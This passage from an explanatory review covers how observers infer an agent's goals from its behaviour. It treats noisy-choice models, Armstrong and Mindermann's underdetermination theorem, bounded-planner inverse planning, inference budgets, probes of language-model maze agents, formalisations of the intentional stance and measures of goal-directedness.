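Five choices are weak evidence, since an agent with no preference has a 19% chance of picking A at least four times. But even from a million choices in the same proportion, the observer could learn only the product of β and the difference in utility. Suppose the observer measures utility in pounds and then adds £5 to option B. The table shows three attributions that fit the original choices equally well, and what each predicts after the change.

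| β | U_A − U_B before the change | Meaning | Chance of picking A after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | weak preference for A, little noise | 3% |
| 0.1 | 13.9 | strong preference for A, much noise | 71% |
| −1 | −1.39 | preference for B, but a tendency to pick what it likes less | 99.8% |

Adding the money seems to settle the question only if we assume the agent wants money. An agent that still picks A almost every time may prefer B, like money, and tend to do the opposite of what it wants. Or it may prefer A, dislike money, and choose sensibly. These two agents would behave identically in every choice involving A, B and any sum of money.

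The noisy-choice rule also treats mistakes as independent accidents. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day, regrets it and wishes to quit. An observer using the rule would become more confident every day that this person prefers smoking. Or suppose Pomerance had failed ten factoring problems in a row. He could physically have written down the right numbers each time, and doing so would have earned him points, so the rule would treat the ten failures as strong evidence that he didn't want to win. Researchers who use the rule know about this weakness. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), for example, uses it but acknowledges that it covers only unsystematic departures from the best act.

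### One behaviour, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general the problem is. They imagine an observer who knows what an agent would do in every possible situation and wants to split this behaviour into a planner and a reward function. The reward function represents the agent's goal by giving a number to every act in every situation. A split fits if the planner, given that reward function, produces exactly the agent's behaviour.

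Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces the behaviour no matter what reward function it receives.

This is a case of underdetermination, in which several attributions fit the same behaviour equally well. Researchers already knew about milder cases. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which acts are best, so nobody needs to know the scale. If an agent always acts perfectly, the observer can remove most of the remaining doubt by watching it in enough different surroundings. But if the agent may be irrational in unknown ways, watching it for longer may not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has already seen all of the agent's behaviour and still can't settle the question.

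Jago's chess player had a winning series of moves but couldn't look far enough ahead to find it. The table gives five descriptions of him, each of which fits every move he would ever make.

| Description | Planner | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | looks a few moves ahead and picks the move that looks best | to win |
| Perfectly rational | always does what serves the goal best | to make exactly the moves he makes |
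| Indifferent | makes these moves whatever the goal is | none |
| Perfectly anti-rational | always does what serves the goal worst | to avoid exactly the moves he makes |
| Intended, reversed | looks a few moves ahead and picks the move that looks worst | to lose |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle descriptions degenerate. An observer could apply the same three to any system, including a thermostat.

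The choice between these descriptions matters even though they all predict the same moves, because an observer who has seen only a few games may want to know what the player would do with an extra hour to think. The intended description implies that the player would probably find better moves, while the reversed one implies that the player would probably find worse ones. The choice wouldn't matter to an observer who already knew what the player would do in every situation, but that observer would have no need to attribute goals.

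The choice of description also matters to anyone who wants to help him. An assistant that accepted the intended description would show him the winning line, while one that accepted the reversed description would help him lose. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which shows that, whatever an assistant does without knowing the agent's goal, the agent might have a goal for which the assistant's loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

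### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour doesn't work as a way to infer its goals. The approach seems natural because scientists often choose this way between theories that fit the same data, and "he wants to win but can't see very far ahead" sounds simpler than "he wants to make exactly these 40 moves".

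They measure the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit the behaviour can reproduce the behaviour by running the planner on the reward function. So no split can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. Each degenerate split consists of the behaviour plus a few extra instructions. The perfectly rational one, for instance, adds "give 1 point for doing this and 0 for anything else" and "pick the act with the most points".
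3. So the degenerate splits are among the simplest that fit.

Reversing a split takes only two minus signs, one for the planner and one for the reward function, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a player who wants to win from one who wants to lose. The argument depends partly on the programming language, since a language could be designed to represent the intended split with a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann have to exclude such languages as unreasonable. They also consider complexity measures that include the program's running time, but these don't single out the intended split either.

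Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that for humans the intended split is more complex than the degenerate ones. The intended split would have to specify every human bias exactly. For example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changes how much people offer for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The split would also have to settle questions about which people disagree, such as whether a certain choice between gambles is irrational. Those decisions add information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

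This part of the argument is weaker for some artificial agents. If the player is a short chess program that looks three moves ahead, the shortest description of its behaviour may well be its search routine plus the aim of winning. The intended split would then be about as simple as any other. But simplicity still couldn't single it out, because the reversed split is just as short. So is the indifferent split, which attributes no goal to the program and treats the same code as a planner that happens to produce these moves.

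### Where assumptions about limits can come from

If an observer can't work out from an agent's behaviour how it falls short of perfect rationality, the observer has to learn this from another source or assume it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they are about what counts as approximately rational for this agent. They don't think the task is hopeless, because people constantly judge what others want and where they went wrong, and often agree. To do so, people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity.

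Human judgement is one source of information about an agent's limitations. It works well for people but, like projection, may mislead an observer about an unfamiliar kind of agent. Psychological experiments are another source, since they can show which inferences and plans people find difficult. The observer may also know that an agent had only ten seconds to move, or be able to watch it on tasks where its goal is clear.

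An observer may be able to read an artificial agent's program. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds one particular pair of cards, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice must either fold or call (match his bet and compare hands), and she calls.

Alice may want the money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call on this hand. Now suppose Alice is following a program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below half. Anyone who could read the program would know which goal she had.

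This works only if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest. If the programmer had used the label "chance of winning" for the estimate of Alice's chance of losing, the observer would get her goal backwards. A neural network's internal states have no labels, so an observer has to work out what they represent before using them in this way.

### False beliefs and temptation

Several research groups have built specific limits into the planner. Evans and colleagues modelled agents that have false beliefs and agents that give in to temptation. Their agents discount a delayed reward by multiplying its value by 1/(1 + kd), where d is the delay and k is how strongly the agent discounts the future. With k = 1 and delays in days, such an agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because it values tomorrow's money at $55. But it prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because it values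 these at about $3.44 and $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, it changes its mind and takes the $100.

Their examples use a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice sets off for the café by the shortest route, passes a donut store just before she gets there, and goes in. She is naive, meaning she didn't foresee that she would be tempted. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated. She knows she would give in to temptation on the short route, so she takes a longer one and reaches the café.

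The observer doesn't know which kind of agent it is watching, so it has to infer the agent's tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise together. Under Evans and colleagues' model, Alice's route implies that either she chooses very noisily or she is naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the café to the donut store, because she set off towards it, but not strongly enough to resist the donuts. If the noodle shop is closed, Beth may have taken her detour because she was heading there without knowing it was shut, and then settled for the café.

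In one case, the model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café, even though the agent had chosen donuts twice and the café only once. On its one visit to the café, the agent had taken Beth's detour, which makes sense as an attempt to avoid temptation. A model that did not account for temptation inferred that the agent preferred donuts and could explain the detour only as noise.

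Evans and colleagues showed the same three episodes to 50 people, and 54% said that the agent preferred the café. That is too close to an even split to support the model strongly, although it does show that people don't simply count choices. Another experiment gives better evidence. Its 120 participants had seen the agent choose the café before and knew that it wasn't mistaken about the restaurants. They rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's.

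Evans and colleagues' model also makes the normative assumption that the agent's real preference is what it values before discounting, and that the pull of the donuts is a bias. An agent whose tastes really changed whenever it came near a donut store could take the same routes. The assumption is reasonable for someone who regrets the donuts afterwards, but the routes alone don't establish it.

### Plans that stop short

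The agents in Evans and colleagues' model could still work out the consequences of every route. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models agents that can't. Each agent searches for a plan until it has examined a randomly chosen number of possible situations. It then follows the plan to the most promising point it found, and searches again from there. Because it doesn't work out every consequence, it can walk into a dead end, just as Jago's player can miss a win.

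The main test was a maze puzzle in which an agent wants one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. In one episode, the agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, but gets stuck because it needed to collect two more keys first. An observer who assumes perfect planning can't explain this, because a perfect planner that wanted the blue gem would have fetched the other keys. If the observer assumes limited planning, the agent's choice to open that door is strong evidence that it wants the blue gem.

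This assumption also reduces the observer's computation. An observer using the noisy-choice rule must calculate the value of every situation for every possible goal before the agent moves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' observer keeps a set of guesses, each made up of a goal and a short plan. It extends a plan only when the agent reaches its end, and gives less weight to guesses that don't match what the agent does. In the maze, this took 0.86 seconds per step on average, compared with 154 seconds for the noisy-choice observer.

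The table shows how often each observer ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of the agent's actions. The last column is for a noisy-choice observer with an unfair advantage. It was given in advance the situations the agent would pass through, so it could concentrate its calculations on them.

| Task | Possible goals | Limited planner | Noisy choice | Noisy choice with advance knowledge |
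|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The ordinary noisy-choice observer did no better than guessing in the maze and the server task, mainly because these have so many possible situations that it couldn't finish its calculations. With advance knowledge, it ranked the true goal first more often than the limited-planner observer did in all four tasks. So these scores show that limited planning makes inference practical, but not that it is needed to find the right goal. Limited planning did lead the observer to give the right goal a higher probability. In the maze, the typical probability at this stage was 0.61 for the limited-planner observer and 0.42 for the observer with advance knowledge.

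Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave their observer another advantage by generating the imperfect behaviour with the same planner the observer assumed. When five people played instead, the observer still ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% with the blocks. The maze figure was lower, at 58%, when the agents followed the noisy-choice rule.

A separate comparison tested whether the inferences resembled human ones. Eight people watched ten episodes from the maze and said which gem they thought the agent wanted. Their answers correlated at 0.89 with the limited planner's and at 0.51 with those of the noisy-choice observer that had advance knowledge. When an agent turned back to fetch a key, people quickly changed their minds about its goal. The noisy-choice observer updated its inference slowly because it could treat turning back as another random step.

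### Mistaken goals and slips

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues added two more kinds of mistake to this planner in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021). An agent may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, as when someone trying to spell "pear" with blocks has "paer" in mind. It may also make an error while carrying out a good plan, such as dropping a block in the wrong place.

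These mistakes lead to different predictions. Someone who takes one step out of the house and turns back for the keys probably had a momentary lapse, whereas someone who turns back at the bus stop probably didn't plan ahead. If the tower of blocks reads "paer", an observer who knows about misspellings expects the agent to swap two letters. The noisy-choice model favoured "reap" instead, because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

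Alanqary and colleagues compared their model with noisy choice and with versions that each lacked one kind of mistake. In the maze task, 18 people judged 16 episodes, and the full model's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.87. In the block task, 27 people judged another 16 episodes, and the correlation was 0.86. The full model matched people best overall in both tasks, but not for every kind of mistake. In the maze, simpler models did slightly better on episodes that contained only slips. In the block task, noisy choice did well even on planning mistakes, probably because the agents corrected them after one or two moves.

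A noisy-choice model may be good enough when mistakes are brief and the agent recovers from them, but it fails badly when an agent pursues a bad plan to the end. In one maze episode, the agent opened a door on its way to the red gem, which made that gem impossible to reach. At that moment, people became sure that the agent wanted the red gem, while the model shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still get.

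The comparison with human judgements shows that people allow for several kinds of mistake when they infer goals, but not that they are right to do so for every agent. For example, both the people and the model would be wrong about a program that plans perfectly but sometimes misreads the colour of a gem.

### Estimating how far an agent plans

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave all their agents the same range of search budgets, so their observer couldn't learn that one agent plans further ahead than another. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, estimated the budget from behaviour. An inference budget is the amount of computation an agent puts into a choice. It is the planning counterpart of Jago's reasoning depth.

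Suppose an agent in a maze goes to an orange star when both an orange and a blue one are easy to find, but goes to the blue one when the route to the orange star is hard to work out. The orange star is still worth just as much and is no further away. Under the noisy-choice rule, the probability of an act depends only on its true value, so the rule can't explain the change. A limited search budget explains it, and an observer who knows the agent has one can help by pointing it in the right direction at the start.

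One method assumes that the agent uses a search procedure it can stop at any time and still get an answer. The observer runs the same procedure and records what it would choose after each step. A single long run shows what an agent with any smaller budget of steps would do, so the observer can compare many budgets with little extra computation and look for the combination of goal and budget that best fits the agent's behaviour.

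Jacob and colleagues first tested this on five simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits. Their model predicted 44% of the agents' moves, compared with 20% for noisy choice, and recovered the five budgets almost perfectly. The test was easy because the agents used exactly the planner the model assumed. Even so, the model didn't fully recover how much the agents valued each exit, and Jacob and colleagues suspect this caused all its remaining errors.

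Two further tests used data from people. The first used a game in which a speaker sees three patches of colour and describes one so that a listener can pick it out. If two of the patches could be called purple, a thoughtful speaker may call the target "blue". The budget in this game is the number of rounds of thinking about how the other person will understand the description. The second test involved predicting moves in human chess games.

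| Test | Fitted separately for | Inference budget | Rival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour game | players' skill | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Colour game | difficulty | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Chess | player's rating | 44.17% | 43.77% |
| Chess | opponent's rating | 44.17% | 43.84% |
| Chess | time allowed | 44.15% | 43.61% |

The competing model in the colour game was a noisy-choice model. The competing model in chess used the same kind of search, but varied how much players relied on it rather than on their first instincts. The differences are tiny, so an observer who only wants to predict the next move gains very little from estimating budgets.

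The estimates are still useful because they are interpretable. Chess players had higher estimated budgets when they were stronger, faced stronger opponents or had more time. In the colour game, the weakest players seemed to describe the patches literally, while the stronger ones sometimes thought about the listener. An observer who has estimated a budget can also roughly predict what would happen if it changed. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem left that question open for the chess player with an extra hour.

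In their work on chess, Jacob and colleagues avoided the theorem by assuming that every player was trying to win. They also estimated budgets for groups of players rather than individuals. If some of the weaker players had been losing on purpose to flatter their opponents, the model would have assigned them a small budget rather than a different goal.

### Goals that are not on a list

Most of these observers chose from a short list of goals that the researchers had written in advance. An agent with some other goal would have looked like a very bad planner for one of the goals on the list. More recent models let the observer come up with goals while watching the agent. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), an observer who sees an agent put the letter I on top of N may propose "pink" as the word the agent is spelling. The observer then checks this proposal against a planner that searches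 only a limited amount at each step.

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) applies the idea to robots that learn by watching. It represents what the demonstrator intends as a short computer program, which can include subgoals and the order in which to do things. The planner is limited both in choosing the steps of the task and in working out the movements for each step. Because these goals are so flexible, an observer can explain almost any odd movement as something the demonstrator meant to do, which makes the assumptions about the planner matter even more.

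The agent's beliefs about its environment are a third unknown, alongside its rewards and its planner. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how far behaviour leaves both beliefs and rewards undetermined. It considers which actions an AI system might take in new circumstances given that uncertainty, rather than trying to find a single correct explanation of its past behaviour. This is a sensible aim for an observer who can't justify assuming a particular planner, though the range of possible actions may be too wide to be useful.

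### Language models in a maze

Two studies from 2026 investigate the goals of a language model, gpt-oss-20b, that navigates mazes drawn in text. The model is given the whole maze and chooses one step at a time. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, point out that when such an agent fails, it may lack the goal or just the ability. Their agent made more mistakes in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls, as one would expect if it had the goal of reaching the exit but limited ability to plan. Rotating or reflecting the maze made no significant difference.

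However, its mistakes were systematic. In one test, the maze contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The agent reached the goal in 98.9% of attempts, and 97.2% of its steps were the best available. But 75% of its other steps went towards the key, and it picked the key up in 17% of attempts. An observer using the noisy-choice rule would probably infer that the agent slightly wanted the key. The agent may instead have briefly believed that it needed the key, since its instructions explained what keys and doors do. Or it may have a habit of moving towards keys, learned from text in which keys are usually useful.

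Changing the maze could help separate these explanations. If the agent knows there is no door and still goes out of its way for the key, a false belief is less likely. Arghal and colleagues argue that observers should also look inside the model. They trained probes to read the agent's position, the goal's position and the agent's planned moves from the model's internal activity, and found that the agent's actions broadly fitted this information.

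Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, combined probes with inverse planning to analyse 3,194 decisions in a maze where the agent needs a key to open a door. They used probes to estimate where the agent believed it was and whether it had the key, and a noisy-choice model with β fixed at 1 to estimate how much it valued each situation. From these estimates they calculated the belief-action gap, which is the value the agent lost by not choosing the best act according to its own estimated beliefs.

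A large gap suggests that the agent failed to act on what it believed and wanted. If the gap is small and the agent still does badly, its beliefs or values are more likely to be at fault. The average gap was 0.47 when Okcu and colleagues made the agent choose immediately, and 0.27 when it could reason first. Yet the probes were less accurate after reasoning, identifying the agent's exact square in 13.1% of held-out cases instead of 34.8%. Reasoning seems to have helped the agent use its information rather than get a clearer picture of the maze. In three cases they describe, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway.

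These measurements depend on the estimated values, which are not very reliable. The estimated values predicted 45.2% of the agent's choices after reasoning and only 29.2% of its immediate choices, while guessing among the four directions would predict 25%. If the estimated values are wrong, an agent that acts perfectly on its real values will seem to have a belief-action gap. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't identify the cause of any particular failure.

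Replacing the noisy-choice rule with an inference budget might give better estimates. The length of the model's written reasoning would usually overestimate this budget. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the agent at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a direction. In a typical decision, its choice stopped changing about halfway through, so the second half of the reasoning made no difference to what it did.

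An observer could instead estimate the budget in mazes where the agent's goal is fairly certain, and then use that estimate to infer goals in other mazes. This assumes that the agent plans equally well in both, which may not hold. The agent planned almost perfectly when it needed the key, but it was distracted by the key and took steps towards it even when it was useless.

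## When attributing a goal says something about the system

Arghal and colleagues' maze agent nearly always reached the exit, so it seems natural to say that it wanted to. Saying that it wanted to make exactly the moves it made would fit its behaviour even better, but would add nothing to a list of those moves. To explain why the first attribution is more useful, we need to know which attributions fit a system and how to choose among those that do.

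### A policy and an imagined environment

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives a mathematical version of Dennett's strategy. It starts with a system's policy, which gives the probability of each possible next output after every possible history of inputs and outputs. The policy fully describes the system's outward behaviour, including what it would do in situations it has never been in, but leaves out whatever happens inside the system.

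The observer then imagines an environment for the system to act in. The environment receives the system's outputs and sends back things for it to sense. At each step it also produces a signal that marks success or no success, which the system can't see. The system's supposed goal is to make success happen at least once. Write S(π, ε) for the probability that policy π achieves this in environment ε. Then

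Attributing ε to a system with policy π is permissible if and only if S(π, ε) ≥ S(π′, ε) for every policy π′.

In other words, no other policy would do better in that environment.

Datteri's robot vacuum cleaner heads for the kitchen when its battery light comes on. An observer might imagine an environment where the docking station is in the kitchen and success means docking. The attribution is permissible because heading for the kitchen is the best policy in that environment. It remains permissible if the docking station is really in the hall, because the imagined environment represents what the robot believes. The observer could also imagine that the docking station is in the hall and that success means being in the kitchen with a low battery. Each imagined environment combines a belief with a goal, and the rule tests only the two together.

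This rule is very easy to satisfy. In an environment where success never happens, every policy has a success probability of zero, so every policy is optimal. The observer may therefore attribute this environment to a chess program, a thermostat or a stone. The attribution is trivial because it is compatible with any behaviour.

A stricter observer might look for an environment that specifies the system's behaviour, meaning that the system's policy is the only optimal one in that environment. Anyone who knew the environment could then work out everything the system would do. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that such an environment exists if and only if the system is deterministic, meaning that its history always determines its next output.

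A system that behaves randomly can't be the only optimal one. If the booking program tosses a coin between the 8:40 and the 8:50, its chance of success is the average of the chances from always choosing the 8:40 and always choosing the 8:50. One of those fixed choices must do at least as well as the coin.

For a deterministic system, the proof builds an environment around the system's own behaviour. An agent in this environment has a 75% chance of success at every step as long as it does exactly what the system would do. Once it departs from that behaviour, it can no longer succeed. The system itself will eventually succeed with probability 1. A rival that behaves identically for nine steps and differs on the tenth fails only if all ten chances go wrong, which happens about once in a million times, but this is enough to make it worse than the system.

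The attributed belief is that the agent must act exactly as it does or lose any chance of success. McGregor and colleagues suspect that explaining a real agent this way would rarely, if ever, be useful. This explanation resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's "perfectly rational" description of the chess player.

The theorem counts against the idea that agents behave in some special way that other systems don't. A program that prints the digits of π passes the test, just as a chess program does. A language model fails if it chooses each word at random from its predicted probabilities, but passes if it is set to always choose the most likely word. Changing this setting doesn't seem to give the model a goal.

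### Updating what the agent believes

Agents learn as they act, so an observer needs to update the beliefs attributed to them. McGregor and colleagues prove that the observer can do this with Bayes' theorem if there are no limits on which policies the agent can follow. The observer conditions the imagined environment on what the agent has done and sensed, and on success not having occurred yet. The agent's remaining policy is then optimal for the updated environment.

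The last condition looks odd, because the agent can't see whether it has succeeded. But suppose the booking program wants to get its user at least one seat to Leeds. It has requested a seat on the 8:40 and received no reply, and it can send only one more request. There is a 90% chance that the first request went through. If it did, a second request for the 8:40 would go through too. If it didn't, the 8:40 is full, and only a request for the 8:50 would work.

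Asking for the 8:40 again has a 90% chance of getting a seat, but in that case the user would already have one. The program should ask for the 8:50, which helps in the only case where the user still needs a seat. It therefore acts as if it were certain that the first request had failed. An observer who left out the extra condition would attribute to the program a 90% belief that the request had gone through. If they then expected the program to make the request most likely to get a seat, they would wrongly predict that it would ask for the 8:40 again.

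The observer can avoid the extra condition by imagining a different environment, in which success can happen only once. A second seat then doesn't count as a success, so the program has no reason to ask for the 8:40 again, even if it is 90% sure the first request went through. McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can always find such a description for an unlimited agent. The two descriptions attribute very different beliefs to the program but predict the same behaviour.

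### The absent-minded driver

The observer can describe a limited agent by comparing its policy only with those that an agent with the same limits could follow. The updating rule still works if such agents can always combine two policies by following one until a particular series of events has happened and then switching to the other. Agents with limited memory often can't do this, because they may not remember that the series has happened.

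McGregor and colleagues illustrate the problem with the absent-minded driver, a puzzle that Piccione and Rubinstein posed in 1997. In their version, a motorway has endlessly many identical exits, and the driver wants to leave at the second. She has no memory, so she never knows whether she has already passed an exit. If she always drives on, she never leaves, and if she always turns off, she leaves too early. If she drives on with probability p at each exit, her chance of leaving at the second is

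p(1 − p)

Her chance of success is highest, at 25%, when p is one half, so the best she can do is toss a coin at every exit. No other policy available to a driver without memory does as well, so her goal and her limits together specify her behaviour, even though it is random.

Suppose she drives past the first exit. In the updated environment, success means turning off at the next one. A driver with no memory could make this as likely as she wanted by turning off more often, but this driver still tosses her coin. An observer who has updated the beliefs he attributes to her will expect her to turn off, and will be wrong half the time. He has counted the exits and she hasn't, so his mistake resembles the omniscience errors in Bio and Khemlani's experiments. He would predict her better by attributing the original problem to her at every exit.

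The failure can also occur in a system that has some memory and doesn't behave randomly. McGregor and colleagues describe a machine with a fixed number of memory states, say ten. It has to press a start button and then keep repeating whichever number from one to ten it was last shown. Repeating ten numbers takes all ten states, so the machine has to give up one number to have a state for pressing the button. They argue informally that it should give up the number that contributes least to success. Once it has pressed the button, it could use that state for the missing number, but its policy doesn't change. The best available policy for the whole task is therefore no longer the best for the rest of it.

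McGregor and colleagues acknowledge two other limitations. Their framework doesn't determine which of the permissible attributions is more natural or useful. It also can't represent someone who believes that a jar contains seven biscuits but doesn't believe that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. The framework treats these as the same belief, as the possible-worlds model does. McGregor and colleagues think an observer would need to distinguish the two beliefs to account for an agent's delays and errors.

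### Agents and devices

One way to judge an attribution is to compare it with a description that doesn't mention goals. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of description. A device description states directly which output follows which input. An agent description states what the system is trying to achieve, and the observer works out the outputs from that.

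A falling stone is better described as a device, because Newton's laws already explain why it follows a parabola, and saying that it wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo could play well just by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. It is still better described as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a device description, which would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers.

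Orseau and colleagues tested this idea on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions were tables that gave a move for every combination of what was in front of the triangle and which way it had last moved. With 24 combinations and four possible moves, there are 4²⁴ tables, or about 280 trillion. There were only four goals, one for each balloon. Both kinds of description allowed for mistakes. The observer began with even odds and applied Bayes' theorem:

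P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

Each probability on the right is an average over all the descriptions of that kind. For almost any short path, there is a table that reproduces it, but there are so many tables that any particular path has a low average probability. A goal makes fewer paths likely, so it gains more support when the triangle follows one of them.

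| What the triangle did | Probability that it was an agent |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 0.00 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 0.00 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 1.00 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 1.00 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 0.08 |

The fourth row shows that an agent can make many mistakes and still be recognisable as one. In the last row, the device description predicted the random path better than the agent description did, but neither predicted it as well as giving each of the four directions an equal chance at every step would have.

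The results depend on which goals the observer considers. Someone might say that the triangle in the second row wanted to avoid walls, but that goal wasn't among those considered. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for a different one. The probability that it was an agent was 1.00 when the agent descriptions allowed a change of goal, but the device description fitted the path far better when they didn't.

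McGregor and colleagues consider their theorem a challenge for this approach, since any deterministic device is also a perfect agent for some goal. Orseau and colleagues avoided the problem in the grid by allowing only four goals. For an unlimited list of goals, they suggest giving shorter descriptions a higher prior probability. But anyone can turn an agent description into a device description by adding a planning program of fixed length. So if only length counts, the agent description can never have more than a fixed advantage over the device description, however long the observer watches. Simplicity couldn't settle Armstrong and Mindermann's problem for a similar reason.

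Orseau and colleagues therefore consider counting computing time as well as a description's length. This gives descriptions in terms of goals a larger advantage, because the method doesn't count the time an agent spends planning. Almost everything might then look like an agent, so they suggest giving goals a lower prior probability. Whether a system counts as an agent then depends on how the observer sets that prior.

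### Doing better than chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how far a system pursues a particular goal. Their score is the improvement in an observer's predictions when the observer assumes this goal instead of guessing. To avoid assuming that the system pursues the goal perfectly, they consider every level of success it could have. For each level, they find the most random policy that does exactly that well. For a single choice, these policies all follow the noisy-choice rule, with different values of β. The score uses whichever value predicts the system best:

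score = max over β of the average of [log P_β(act) − log(1/n)]

where n is the number of options.

In the main example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives an 80% chance to the direction of the cheese, and the average natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's actual move is −0.50. Assigning each direction a 50% chance gives −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moved at random would score zero, and one that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

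Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, so the arbitrary scale of the mouse's preferences doesn't matter. But a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues note that someone could give such a mouse a negative score. The observer would then know how its behaviour relates to the cheese, but not whether it hates cheese or is perfectly bad at getting it.

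Without a restriction, every deterministic system would have the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues exclude this goal by scoring a system only against variables other than its own actions, such as whether it gets the cheese. A system that can't affect the chosen variable always scores zero. If the observer doesn't know which goal to test, an algorithm can search through many utility functions for the one with the highest score.

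They tried both versions in a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal while the wind blows it towards a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they replaced more of the agent's best moves with random ones. It also fell when they enlarged the target area from one square to as many as four along each of two edges, even though the agent still always made the best move. Reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it, because more policies do well.

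When the algorithm could choose the goal, the score stayed high for the larger targets. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so the highest-scoring goal was to reach those squares in particular, even though the agent got the same reward for every target square. An observer who relied only on the highest score would attribute a narrower goal than the one the agent was optimising.

The measure can also give a high score to something that is only a means to an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect its target only through some intermediate state, its score for that state is at least as high as its score for the target. This helps an observer who can't wait for the final result, because an agent working towards an outcome next week must already show signs of it in how it affects tomorrow's state. But the observer couldn't tell from the score alone which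 of the two the agent wanted for its own sake.

To compute the score, the observer needs a record of what the system did and also has to be able to run other policies in the same environment, to find out what a system with the supposed goal would do. The score applies only to the situations the system reaches, so two almost identical systems can have very different scores if they make a different first move and then spend their time in different situations.

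### How objective are these measures?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It begins with technical counterexamples about a mouse pursuing cheese in a maze. If there is no cheese, every path is equally good, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing the cheese. The same happens if a stone replaces the mouse, or if a black hole replaces the cheese and pulls in the mouse whichever way it goes.

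These cases don't seem to undermine MacDermott and colleagues' measure. When every move has the same value, the noisy-choice rule gives them all the same probability, whatever β is. Assuming the goal then predicts behaviour no better than guessing, so the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score available in such a maze, so it shows only that every behaviour is equally goal-directed. But zero seems right if the observer wants to know whether attributing the goal helps to predict anything.

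The counterexamples do show that the score conflates what a system wants with what it can do. A mouse that loves cheese but has no sense of smell might also score zero. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method that Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2025 to separate the two. The observer tests the agent's abilities in controlled settings, works out the best an agent with those abilities could do, and compares that with what the agent actually does. If the agent does worse, it didn't fully use its abilities.

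Another objection is that the same behavior can fit several goals, some more specific than others. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, or may only want to stop being hungry. In the grid with the larger targets, the measure ranked a goal that was too specific above the right one. The observer could test some of these differences by offering the mouse other food or moving the squares, but there will always be finer distinctions to test.

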